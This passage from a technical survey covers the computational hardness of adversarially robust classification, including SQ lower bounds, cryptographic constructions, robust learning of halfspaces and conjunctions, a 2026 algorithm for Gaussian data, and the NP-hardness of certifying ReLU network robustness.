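An SQ algorithm receives only averages over the data, each with an error of up to $\tau$. Suppose the learner tests a direction $v$ when the secret direction is $u$. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.02. An input's component along $v$ is therefore nearly all Gaussian noise, with only a small contribution from its component along $u$.

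The following quantity measures how much evidence about $u$ a test for $v$ can pick up:

$$\chi=\mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\frac{p_u(X)}{g(X)}\cdot\frac{p_v(X)}{g(X)}\right]-1.$$

Here $X$ is Gaussian, $g$ is its density, and $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the densities of one class when the secret direction is $u$ or $v$. We can expand $\chi$ in powers of $c$, the cosine between $u$ and $v$. The terms up to $c^m$ vanish because they depend only on the first $m$ moments, which match those of the bell curve. With $m = 19$ and $c = 0.02$, the remainder is on the order of $0.02^{20}$, or about $10^{-34}$.

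A query helps only if its average over the data differs by more than $\tau$ from its average over pure noise. Suppose that one query does this for $s$ different secret directions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$s\le\frac{\beta}{\tau^2-\chi},$$

where $\beta$ is the value of $\chi$ when $u$ and $v$ are the same direction. Each query can therefore rule out only a few directions, as long as $\tau^2$ is well above $\chi$. There are exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so the learner needs exponentially many queries. The alternative is to measure averages to within about $10^{-17}$, which would take about $10^{34}$ examples.

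The same argument works for $k$ secret directions, but $\beta$ and $\chi$ grow quickly with $k$, and the proof fails once $k/m$ exceeds roughly $\log d/\log m$. The hidden classifier's robustness radius is on the order of $\sqrt{k/m}$, so this limits how robust it can be.

### What the theorem rules out

In the full theorem, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are any sufficiently small positive constants, and $\Omega(\cdot)$ means "at least a constant times". There is a family of tasks in $d$ dimensions with these properties:

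- Almost all inputs have a length of at most the order of $\sqrt d$.
- A polynomial-time algorithm learns an accurate linear classifier.
- Some classifier has a robust error of at most $2^{-d^{\Omega(\gamma)}}$ at a radius on the order of $1/\sqrt\gamma$, and about $d$ examples are enough to identify one with a robust error of 1%.
- For any radius above $\rho$, an SQ algorithm needs at least $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ queries to reach a robust error of 1%, even if its answers are accurate to within $2^{-d^{\Omega(\gamma)}}$.

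The attacker can be very weak, since $\rho$ can be tiny. The hidden classifier withstands much larger changes, though these are still small compared with the inputs. Bubeck and colleagues can raise the radius it withstands to almost $\sqrt{\log d}$ if they allow the SQ algorithm less precise answers. In 3,072 dimensions, $\sqrt{\log d}$ is about 2.8, while a typical input has a length of about 55.

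The theorem applies even to algorithms given more accurate averages than any polynomial number of examples could provide. It doesn't cover nearest-neighbour classification, which compares a new input with individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues expect that method to fail too, because an input's distances to examples of the two classes follow almost the same distribution. The theorem also doesn't cover lattice methods, but those tolerate only exponentially small noise, and the blur of $1/m$ is much larger.

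### A version based on factoring

Cryptography can extend the result to every efficient algorithm, if an unproved assumption holds. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a pseudo-random generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. One class consists of random strings and the other of the generator's outputs.

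Suppose the seeds have 500 bits and the outputs have 1,000. There are then at most $2^{500}$ outputs among $2^{1000}$ strings, and fewer than one string in two billion is within 100 bit flips of an output. A classifier that answers "output" for every string within 50 flips of an output is therefore robust to 50 flips. But no efficient program can tell outputs from random strings noticeably better than by guessing, so no efficient program can compute this classifier. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues pointed out that this case was missing from the original list of four explanations for adversarial examples.

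To make the robust classifier efficient but hard to find, the construction uses a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs recognisable. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator uses a number $N$ that is the product of two large primes, each leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4. It starts from a square modulo $N$, repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even. For $N=77$ and a starting value of 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, so the output begins 1, 1, 0, 0. A root is easy to check by squaring it, as $9^2=81$ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 77. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 times 11 can also find a root easily by working with each prime separately.

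In the learning task, each input of one class contains a seed followed by the bits it generates. Anyone who knows the prime factors of $N$ can recompute the bits and check them against the input. The proof assumes that without the factors, no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo $N$ from certain non-squares (the quadratic residuosity assumption). A large quantum computer could break this assumption by factoring $N$ quickly, so the task would not stay hard for it. As before, an extra coordinate that contains the label makes ordinary learning easy.

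Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a gap in this construction. The trapdoor lets the classifier recognise unaltered outputs, but after an attack the classifier has to try every combination of bits that the attacker might have flipped. A 1,000-bit string has about 166 million possible combinations of three flips and more than $10^{23}$ of ten. The classifier is therefore efficient only against a small, fixed number of flips.

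### An encrypted label next to a plain one

Degwekar and colleagues closed the gap with error-correcting codes. They also replaced the generator with a pseudorandom function $F_K$, which uses a secret key $K$ to turn any string $r$ into a bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict the bit for a new string, however many other string-bit pairs it is given.

A small task built in the same way has inputs of 646 bits:

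- a random string $r$ of 128 bits, with each bit written five times
- the encrypted label, which is the true label if $F_K(r)=0$ and the opposite label if $F_K(r)=1$, also written five times
- the true label, written once.

Someone with the key takes the majority in each group of five, computes $F_K(r)$ and decrypts the label. This gives the right answer even after any two bits are flipped. A learner without the key soon learns to copy the last bit, which always equals the label, and reaches 100% standard accuracy. An attacker who flips that bit reduces its accuracy to zero. A learner that ignores the last bit has to predict $F_K$ on strings it has never seen, so it is right half the time. Adversarial training would at best teach a network to ignore the last bit, which would leave it at 50% on unaltered inputs as well.

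More data would not help. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so 150 examples almost certainly leave only the right one out of $2^{128}$. The difficulty is finding that key without trying all of them.

Degwekar and colleagues use a better error-correcting code than fivefold repetition, so the classifier with the key can withstand flips in an eighth of all the bits. Their proof assumes only that some one-way function exists, so it would still hold if someone found a fast factoring method.

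*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal version of this construction. It takes any class of functions that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, repeats each input bit and appends the label once. An efficient robust learner for the new task would give an efficient ordinary learner for the original class. The hardness in such tasks therefore comes from an ordinary learning problem, which non-robust learners avoid by reading the appended label, a single bit that an adversary can flip.

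### When no efficient robust classifier exists

Degwekar and colleagues also constructed tasks for which even a perfect training method would fail. They replaced $F_K$ with a function $g$ that no efficient program can predict better than chance. A random function works, and the proof requires no unproved assumption. A function from 128-bit strings to single bits has $2^{128}$ outputs to specify, and there are far too few programs of moderate size to approximate more than a negligible share of these functions. A robust classifier still exists mathematically, since one can correct the flipped bits and look up $g(r)$ in an enormous table.

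In this task, whatever produces the data also has to compute $g$. One-way functions remove this problem by letting us generate a hard question together with its answer. The data are then easy to produce even though an attacked input is hard to classify.

Another task uses random linear codes, which are sets of bit strings defined by parity equations. One class contains the strings in the code, and the other contains the same strings with every bit flipped. Ordinary learning is easy because simple algebra recovers the code from examples, and the learner can even generate new examples of both classes. The attacker flips random bits, which turns classification into learning parity with noise, a version of learning with errors that uses arithmetic modulo 2.

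How hard robust classification is depends on the number of flips. For strings of $m=10{,}000$ bits, the proof shows that a robust classifier is hard to learn with $0.1\sqrt m$, or 10, flips. An efficient one exists, but it relies on a trapdoor that has to be generated together with the code. With $0.1m$, or 1,000, flips, a stronger assumption implies that no efficient robust classifier exists, although an inefficient one still does. The example also shows that being able to generate realistic data does not guarantee robust classification.

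### Simple rules and too many flipped bits

Gourdeau and colleagues also studied a simple class of rules, monotone conjunctions, which label an input positive if certain bits are all 1. The inputs are $n$ random bits. Under the true-label definition, no polynomial number of examples is enough for robust learning if the number of bits the attacker may flip grows faster than $\log n$. If it grows no faster than $\log n$, an efficient robust learner exists.

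Suppose inputs have 100 bits and the true rule is one of two candidates. Under the first, an input is positive if bits 1 to 40 are all 1, and under the second, it is positive if bits 41 to 80 are all 1. A random input satisfies each rule with probability $2^{-40}$, less than one in a trillion. A million training examples will almost certainly all be negative, so a learner cannot tell from them which rule is true. A classifier that always answers "negative" has almost no standard error.

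An attacker who can flip up to 20 bits can set all of bits 41 to 80 to 1 in more than half of all inputs, because those inputs already have at least 20 ones there. The second rule labels the altered input positive, while the first almost always labels it negative. When the rules disagree, any classifier is wrong under one of them, so its robust error averaged over the two rules is at least about 25%.

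An attacker who may flip only five bits can make an input positive only if at least 35 of its 40 relevant bits are already ones. Fewer than one input in a million has that many, so always answering "negative" is robust. If the rule involved only seven bits, one example in 128 would be positive and the learner could identify the rule exactly. So when the attacker has few flips, every rule is either short enough to learn or too long for the attacker to exploit.

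This limit is on data, not computation, and it depends on the definition of robustness. Under the constant-prediction definition, always answering "negative" would be almost perfectly robust in this example, even against 20 flips. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem that few examples are enough does not contradict the result, because their learner has to check whether an attacker could win on each training example, and under the true-label definition that check requires labels for altered inputs.

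A learner that could ask for such labels could easily learn conjunctions. It could start with the input whose bits are all 1 and switch each bit to 0 in turn, keeping the others at 1. If the label becomes negative, that bit belongs to the rule. For 100 bits, this takes 100 questions.

### Halfspaces after the refutation of ETH

A halfspace classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies proper learners, which always output a halfspace, on data that may contain wrong labels. The learner's robust error must be within a constant factor of the best halfspace's. The best halfspace's error is measured under perturbations of radius $\gamma$, and the learner's under a slightly smaller radius.

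Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. An attacker who may change each coordinate by up to $\gamma$ can then shift the weighted sum by up to $\gamma$, so a robust learner must find weights that put the sum on the correct side of zero by more than $\gamma$ for most examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues start from a known learner that adjusts its weights after each mistake and makes at most $M$ mistakes if all the labels are right. Wrong labels could mislead this learner, so their program repeatedly gives it a random example that the current halfspace gets wrong. Some of these examples may be mislabeled, but if the current halfspace is still clearly worse than the best one, a fixed share must have usable labels. The program restarts a number of times exponential in $M$ and keeps the best result.

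For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $M$ is on the order of $(\log d)/\gamma^2$, so the running time is $d^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the running time is $2^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ times a polynomial. With $\gamma=0.1$, $d=3072$ and the hidden constants set to 1, these come to about $10^{349}$ and $10^{30}$ steps, ignoring the polynomial factors.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no proper learner can substantially improve the exponent $1/\gamma^2$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks if the randomized Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH) holds. This hypothesis is stronger than ETH and states that no subexponential algorithm, even with random choices, can tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas in which every setting violates at least some fixed share of the conditions. The algorithms that refuted ETH decide whether any formula is satisfiable, so Gap-ETH is false too. In 2020, Diakonikolas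 and colleagues left open whether the result could be proved from ETH alone, but such a proof would also have relied on a false assumption.

The learning algorithm does not depend on these hypotheses, and its running time may still be close to the best possible. But the paper no longer has a proof that $\ell_\infty$ attacks are harder to handle than $\ell_2$ attacks. The evidence that the $\ell_2$ running time is nearly optimal also fails, because it came from earlier work that used the same hypotheses.

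Another hardness result from the same paper still stands. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $\gamma=0.5$ and no slack in the radius, no polynomial-time proper learner comes within any constant factor of the best robust error. This assumes only that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. According to the paper, assuming ETH would raise the lower bound on running time to $2^{(d/\delta)^c}$ for some $c>0$, where $\delta$ is the additional error allowed. The same bound follows from the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes $2^{n^{c}}$ steps for some $c>0$, which the new algorithms do not contradict.

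Proper learning of halfspaces from mislabelled data is already NP-hard without an attacker, and the proof of the surviving result starts from that fact. These results therefore do not show that halfspaces are hard to learn because of the robustness requirement. The theorems also leave open whether improper learners could be faster, and they concern the worst possible distribution of inputs. Learning can be much easier if, for example, the distribution is known to be Gaussian.

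### Are these tasks too artificial to matter?

The cryptographic tasks rely on inputs that contain an encrypted label, and nobody has found such a label in a photograph. Diakonikolas and colleagues call these tasks artificial because they do not correspond to natural classes of classifiers. In their first paper, Bubeck and colleagues said the most important open question for their thesis was whether robust learning is also hard for natural distributions. They added that there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images would look like.

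If cryptography is possible at all, no efficient learning method can find a robust classifier for every task that has an efficient one. The tasks that show this are artificial, but they are enough to rule out a general guarantee, so any proof that training produces robust networks has to use some special property of the data.

Some less contrived classifiers are also hard to learn robustly. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a result by Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan that robustly learning classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold is intractable for proper learners, even when some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Degwekar and colleagues consider their task with linear codes more natural than the others because people studied noisy codewords long before adversarial examples, though they admit this is subjective.

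Their main reply is a theorem that formalizes the objection. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but is hard to learn, then applying the attack to examples of both classes produces two distributions that differ greatly, because the robust classifier can tell them apart. Yet no efficient learner can do so. Any such pair of distributions that a computer can sample can be used to construct a one-way function. Under some further conditions, the task also yields a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if image classification yielded cryptography. They suggest that, for natural tasks, an efficient robust learner probably exists wherever a robust classifier does, and that researchers have not found it yet.

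That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, as they partly acknowledge, because their theorem covers only tasks in which a single efficient attack defeats every efficient learner. Attacks on image networks usually use the gradients of the network they target, so the failures seen in practice don't necessarily meet this condition. An image task could be hard to learn robustly with every known training method without providing a basis for any cryptography.

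Benchmark results are more direct evidence that photographs differ from these tasks. On the cryptographic tasks, no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing under attack. On CIFAR-10, the most robust networks classify about three quarters of images correctly under attack, compared with 10% for guessing. Efficient training therefore finds many robust features in photographs, and computational hardness could explain at most part of the remaining gap.

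## An efficient algorithm for robust learning under Gaussian data

The hard learning tasks of Bubeck and colleagues and of Degwekar and colleagues depend on specially constructed inputs. But *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn robustly from standard Gaussian inputs whenever a sufficiently simple robust classifier exists. The proof makes no assumptions about the labels, so some may be wrong.

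### Boundary volume

The boundary volume of a classifier $f$ at radius $r$ is the probability that an input lies within Euclidean distance $r$ of a point with a different answer:

$$\mathrm{Bdry}_r(f)=\Pr_X\big[\exists z,\ \|z\|_2\le r:\ f(X+z)\ne f(X)\big].$$

Boundary volume includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which the boundary error in Zhang and colleagues' identity excludes. Constant-prediction robust error is therefore at most standard error plus boundary volume.

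A classifier has boundary ratio $K$ if its boundary volume is at most $Kr$ for every $r>0$. For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, an input is within $r$ of the boundary when one standard Gaussian variable lies between $-r$ and $r$. The density of that variable is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40, so this probability is at most $0.80r$. A halfspace therefore has $K=0.8$ in any number of dimensions, and an attacker with $r=0.1$ can change its output on 8% of inputs. A rule that combines the outputs of $m$ halfspaces can only change its output where one of them does, so its boundary ratio is at most $0.8m$.

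The bound $Kr$ is trivial once $r$ reaches $1/K$, which is small compared with the typical input length of 55 in 3,072 dimensions. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, any classifier that gives each of two answers half the time has at least as much boundary volume as a halfspace through the origin, which already has 68% at $r=1$.

### Why an accurate polynomial can be fragile

The standard way to learn such classifiers is polynomial regression. With labels of 0 and 1, the learner finds the polynomial $P$ of limited degree that minimises the average of $|P(x)-y|$, and predicts 1 wherever $P(x)$ exceeds some threshold. This works because a small random shift of the input rarely changes the output of a classifier with a small boundary ratio. Averaging the classifier over such shifts therefore changes it little and produces a smooth function that a low-degree polynomial can approximate.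 Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio developed this argument in 2008. Combined with a 2026 refinement, it implies that a degree of $K^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best error.

The Gaussian assumption matters even without an attacker. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes that learning halfspaces from partly mislabelled data is intractable when the inputs can follow any distribution.

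Lange and Vasilyan (2025) pointed out in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* that the resulting classifier may be fragile even if every classifier it competes with is robust. For $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the degree is about 100. The product of the first 100 coordinates, for example, is a polynomial of degree 100 whose sign flips whenever one of them crosses zero. Each coordinate has a 0.8% chance of lying within 0.01 of zero, so 55% of inputs have at least one coordinate that close. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.01 can change the sign on all of these, compared with 0.8% of inputs for a halfspace. Regression on labels from a halfspace would not return this particular polynomial, but the method does not rule out an accurate one with many thin regions of wrong answers.

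### Bounding the worst case with an extra coordinate

Suppose the learner picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1. An attacker can change the answer at $x$ only if the threshold falls between the lowest and highest values of $P$ within distance $r$ of $x$. The average boundary volume over all thresholds is therefore at most the average gap between these two values. An obvious approach is to look for an accurate polynomial whose average gap is on the order of $Kr$, much as TRADES does for neural networks.

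Such polynomials exist, but maximizing a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient program can check the requirement directly. Running an attack, as in adversarial training, gives only a lower bound on this maximum. Limiting the polynomial's slope everywhere would give an upper bound, but an accurate polynomial must rise steeply from 0 to 1 near the decision boundary.

Lange and colleagues get a usable upper bound by adding a coordinate $a$ that stands in for distance to the boundary. They look for a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ that gives the prediction when $a=0$. For positive $a$, it should approximate the answer after the region labelled 1 has grown by $a$ in every direction, and for negative $a$, the answer after that region has shrunk by $|a|$. The training data show only which side of the boundary each input is on, not how far away the boundary is. A condition on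 the slopes makes up for the missing distances:

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|_2\ \le\ \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

In other words, a small increase in $a$ raises $Q$ at least as much as moving $x$ by the same distance can. Now let $z$ be any point within $r$ of $x$. Start at $(x,r)$ and move $x$ in a straight line to $z$ while lowering $a$ steadily from $r$ to 0. At every step, lowering $a$ costs at least as much as moving $x$ can gain, so $Q$ never rises along the way and $Q(z,0)\le Q(x,r)$. The same argument starting from $(x,-r)$ gives a lower bound, so

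$$Q(x,-r)\ \le\ Q(z,0)\ \le\ Q(x,r).$$

Two evaluations of $Q$ therefore bound its value at every point the attacker can reach.

For a halfspace that outputs 1 when the first coordinate $x_1$ is positive, one smooth function that meets the condition is $Q(x,a)=\Phi\big((x_1+a)/0.1\big)$, where $\Phi$ is again the bell curve's cumulative probability. Its slopes in $x_1$ and $a$ are equal. With $r=0.05$, the bounds at $x_1=0.3$ are 0.994 and 0.9998, so a random threshold falls between them with probability 0.6%. At $x_1=0$ the bounds are 0.31 and 0.69, and the probability is 38%. Few inputs are that close to the boundary, so the average probability over all inputs is about 4%, the same as the halfspace's boundary volume at this radius. The slope can be steep near the boundary because the method limits only the average gap between the bounds.

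The learner minimises the average of $|Q(x,0)-y|$ while keeping the average of $Q(x,r)-Q(x,-r)$ on the order of $Kr$ and enforcing the slope condition. The objective and constraints are all convex in the polynomial's coefficients, so a standard optimiser can get arbitrarily close to the best solution without getting stuck at a local optimum.

The analysis does not guarantee that an accurate polynomial of limited degree can satisfy the slope condition exactly. The algorithm therefore allows a tiny average violation, then smooths $Q$ by averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $\varepsilon/K$. The noise distributions around nearby points overlap, so the smoothed violation cannot be tiny at one point and large at the other. After smoothing, the bounds hold, with a margin of $r$ on each side, around all but a fraction $Kr/4$ of inputs. This step requires the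 allowed violation to be exponentially small in $(r/\sigma)^2$, so larger radii need polynomials of higher degree.

A random threshold gives low error and low boundary volume on average, but a single threshold may not match both averages. At least four fifths of thresholds keep both quantities within ten times their averages, which is enough if a constant-factor increase in error is acceptable. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best error, the algorithm combines three thresholds. It divides the space into parallel strips with at most 24 cuts and assigns one of the three to each strip, so that each threshold receives its proper share of the errors and of the fragile inputs. Lange and colleagues credit GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with proposing both the extra coordinate and this rounding argument.

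### What "efficient" means here

Let $\mathrm{opt}_K$ be the lowest standard error of any classifier with boundary ratio at most $K$, where $K\ge1$. For any radius $r\le 1/K$, the algorithm returns with high probability a classifier $h$ with

$$\Pr[h(X)\ne Y]\le \mathrm{opt}_K+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{Bdry}_r(h)\le O(Kr).$$

Its running time is

$$d^{\,\tilde O\left(K^2/\varepsilon^2\,+\,K^4r^2/\varepsilon^4\right)},$$

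where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. If $Kr$ is no larger than about $\varepsilon$, the exponent is on the order of $K^2/\varepsilon^2$. Setting $\varepsilon=Kr$ gives a robust error of at most $\mathrm{opt}_K+O(Kr)$ in time $d^{\tilde O(1/r^2)}$.

The algorithm is efficient only in the sense that its running time is polynomial in $d$ for fixed $K$, $r$ and $\varepsilon$. With $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is on the order of 100 before constants and logarithms. A polynomial of degree 100 in 3,073 variables has about $10^{191}$ coefficients, too many to write down. With the proof's constants, the degree would be at least 75,000 even for a radius of 0.01. The robustness guarantee is also loose. The cuts between strips can add about $19r$ to the boundary volume, and the whole bound exceeds $25r$, so it guarantees nothing unless the radius is below 0.04.

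Most of this complexity is present even without an attacker. Lange and colleagues cite a lower bound of $d^{\Omega(K^2/\varepsilon^2)}$ on the complexity of ordinary learning by SQ algorithms when the labels may be wrong. For small radii, robustness therefore increases the exponent by at most constant and logarithmic factors. For larger radii, a gap remains between the general upper bound of $K^2/\varepsilon^4$ on the exponent and the lower bound of $K^2/\varepsilon^2$. With $K=1$, $r=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these bounds are 10,000 and 100.

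The next table shows how the exponent depends on the type of classifier the learner must compete with, for radii with $Kr\le\varepsilon$. It leaves out constants and further logarithmic factors.

| Region that the classifier labels 1 | Boundary ratio $K$ | Exponent of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| A ball | constant | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| An intersection of $m$ halfspaces | $\sqrt{\log m}$ | $(\log m)/\varepsilon^2$ |
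| A box with sides parallel to the axes | $\sqrt{\log d}$ | $(\log d)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any combination of $m$ halfspaces | $m$ | $m^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any convex set | $d^{1/4}$ | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ |

For convex sets, the exponent grows with the dimension, so the running time is not polynomial. In 3,072 dimensions with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is about 5,500. Another SQ algorithm could not help much, because all SQ algorithms need at least $2^{\Omega(\sqrt d)}$ steps to learn convex sets, even without an attacker. For boxes, the running time is only slightly above polynomial when $\varepsilon$ is fixed.

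### Which trade-offs disappear

Before this result, some robust classifiers might have been efficiently learnable only through fragile approximations, or might have had no approximation that was both robust and easy to compute. Lange and colleagues rule out both possibilities for Gaussian data, apart from the gap in the dependence on $\varepsilon$. When polynomial regression is computationally feasible, robust learning at small radii is too, with a similar exponent in the running time.

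Accuracy and robustness can still conflict, because $\mathrm{opt}_K$ may be much higher than the error of the best unrestricted classifier. In a Gaussian version of Zhang and colleagues' striped task, with stripes of width 0.01, the correct classifier has a boundary ratio of about 200, while classifiers with a boundary ratio of 1 have errors close to 50%. The algorithm can approach the best error for either value of $K$, so having to find the classifier efficiently adds little error, but the conflict caused by the narrow stripes remains.

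Bubeck and colleagues' SQ-hard task is not a counterexample, because its inputs leave gaps along the secret directions, and a complicated boundary can run through those gaps without coming close to many inputs. Gaussian data have no such gaps, so a boundary that passes through the bulk of the data always has inputs near it. A robust classifier can therefore have only a small amount of boundary, which is why a low-degree polynomial approximates the classifier well.

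With no assumption about the inputs, learning every classifier with a small boundary ratio can take exponentially many examples. Lange and colleagues consider inputs drawn from an exponentially large set of points that are all far apart. Every labelling of these points is robust, because an attacker cannot move one point close to another. The labels of some points therefore give no information about the labels of the rest.

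Between these extremes, the algorithm also works for strongly log-concave distributions (those whose density falls away from a single peak at least as fast as some Gaussian's) that have mean 0 and the same variance in every direction. This extension relies on a theorem about polynomial approximation that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026. The extension doesn't cover data in well-separated clusters. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that different classes of photographs are far apart, so the result gives little direct information about image classifiers.

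### Correcting a fragile classifier afterwards

Lange and Vasilyan had already solved the problem for halfspaces in 2025, under a wider range of distributions and in time $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. Their algorithm also starts with polynomial regression, but limits how often random noise may change the classifier's answer. A correction step then tests each input with random shifts and flips the classifier's answer if too many of the shifts change it. This step, a form of randomized smoothing, removes small, isolated regions of wrong answers.

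The correction is safe for halfspaces because at most half of all random shifts can move a point across a flat boundary, so the test never flags part of a halfspace as an island. It fails for a thin band between two parallel planes $r/100$ apart. Random shifts on the scale of $r$ move almost every point in the band outside it, so the correction erases the band and leaves a classifier that always gives the same answer. The error is too large if the band contains more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The extra coordinate avoids this problem because the 2026 algorithm limits the polynomial's range from the start and does not need to flip answers afterwards.

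Both algorithms could help someone who doesn't trust the company that trained a model. The 2025 classifiers have a special form that a user can check. If randomness does not make polynomial-time algorithms more powerful (P = BPP), an efficient test rejects every input whose answer an attacker could change and accepts all but a share of order $r+\varepsilon$ of the rest. The user could also label fresh Gaussian inputs with the untrusted model and use the 2026 algorithm to train a replacement on them. The replacement has a small boundary volume even if the original does not, but it matches the original's answers closely only if the original is close to a robust classifier.

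*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) studies how to repair a supplied classifier without assuming anything about the data. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a company, which claims that the classifier has a small boundary volume. To decide whether it is safe to deploy, the bank runs a program that can query the classifier at any point and draw samples from the data. The program must either reject the classifier or return a corrected version that stays close to the original and has a small boundary volume. It may not reject the classifier if the company's claim is true. This setup is modeled on testable learning, in which a learner may refuse data that violate its assumptions, but any classifier it returns must be accurate.

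Without the Gaussian assumption, the guaranteed radius is much smaller. According to Lange and colleagues, the corrected classifier is robust only at a radius about $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the claimed one, and Zampetakis and colleagues proved that this loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 pictures, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so a classifier claimed to be robust at the common benchmark radius of 0.5 would have a guaranteed radius of about 0.009, which is roughly two brightness steps in one colour of a single pixel. The factor is plausible because random noise of total length $R$ spreads over all $d$ directions and moves only about $R/\sqrt d$ in any one of them, while an attacker can put the whole change into a single direction.

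The corrected classifier may also disagree with the original on a share of inputs that depends on the claimed boundary volume. Keeping the two closer requires a more regular boundary and a limit on the radius. The 2026 learning algorithm has neither restriction and loses only a constant factor in boundary volume at the same radius, but it requires Gaussian data and a target whose boundary volume is small at every scale.

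## Proving that a given network is robust

The algorithm of Lange and colleagues comes with a proof that an attacker can change the returned classifier's answer on only a small share of inputs. Ordinary and adversarial training give no such proof, so anyone who receives a trained network has to check its robustness separately. This means determining whether, with the weights fixed, any change within the radius alters the network's answer at a given input. Failed attacks don't prove that no such change exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

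### How a network can encode a logic formula

Most hardness results about checking concern ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum $s$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,s)$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking these networks is NP-complete. Given a range for each input and linear conditions on the outputs, the task is to decide whether any input within those ranges produces outputs that meet the conditions. This problem is in NP because anyone can test a proposed input by running the network on it, and it is NP-hard because small ReLU circuits can represent any 3-SAT formula.

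Take a formula with two conditions, or clauses: "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" and "not $a$ or not $b$ or $c$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU per clause is enough:

$$y_1=1-\max(0,\;c-a-b),\qquad y_2=1-\max(0,\;a+b-c-1).$$

The first clause fails only if $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $c$ is 1. In that case $y_1$ is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Likewise, $y_2$ is 0 only if $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0.

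A network's inputs can also be fractions, which would let an attacker cheat. If every variable is ½, the circuit for every clause outputs 1, even in a formula that has no solution. A further circuit, $\max(0,\tfrac12-a)+\max(0,a-\tfrac12)$, prevents this. It measures how far $a$ is from ½, and between 0 and 1 it reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends. (Katz and colleagues use a similar circuit, but the condition they print for it also admits ½. Requiring the circuit's output to be as large as possible repairs the proof.)

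The network then adds $y_1$, $y_2$ and twice each variable's distance from ½. The total is at most 5, and it equals 5 exactly when $a$, $b$ and $c$ solve the formula, for example at (1, 0, 1). The network answers "stop" if the total is 5 and "go" otherwise. At (½, ½, ½) the total is 2, so the answer is "go". An attacker who can change each input by up to ½ can turn it into "stop" exactly when the formula has a solution. A certificate for this point and radius would therefore prove that the formula has none. With $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the network needs only $m+2n$ ReLUs, so a polynomial-time checker for all ReLU networks would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

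### Approximation and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Approximating a network's robustness is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for attacks measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, for every network with $n$ neurons, a certified radius within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the size of the smallest successful attack. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.

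The proof starts from the set cover problem, which is to find the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. Suppose the elements are four jobs, and each set contains the jobs one worker can do. Worker A can do jobs 1 and 2, worker B can do jobs 3 and 4, and worker C can do jobs 2 and 3. The network has one input for each worker and one circuit for each job, which switches on if any worker who can do the job is switched on. The output changes only when all four jobs are covered. Starting from all zeros, the smallest successful attack switches on A and B, so its size is 2, the size of the smallest team that can do every job. Set cover is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of about $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of elements, so the size of the smallest successful attack is equally hard to approximate.

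Both hardness results assume only P ≠ NP, so the refutation of ETH does not affect them. One corollary in the same paper does assume ETH and is therefore no longer supported. It states that the approximation takes at least about $2^{n^c}$ steps for some fixed $c$ between 0 and 1. A bound of the same form, perhaps with a smaller $c$, would follow if 3-SAT takes $2^{n^{c'}}$ steps for some $c'>0$, which remains possible.

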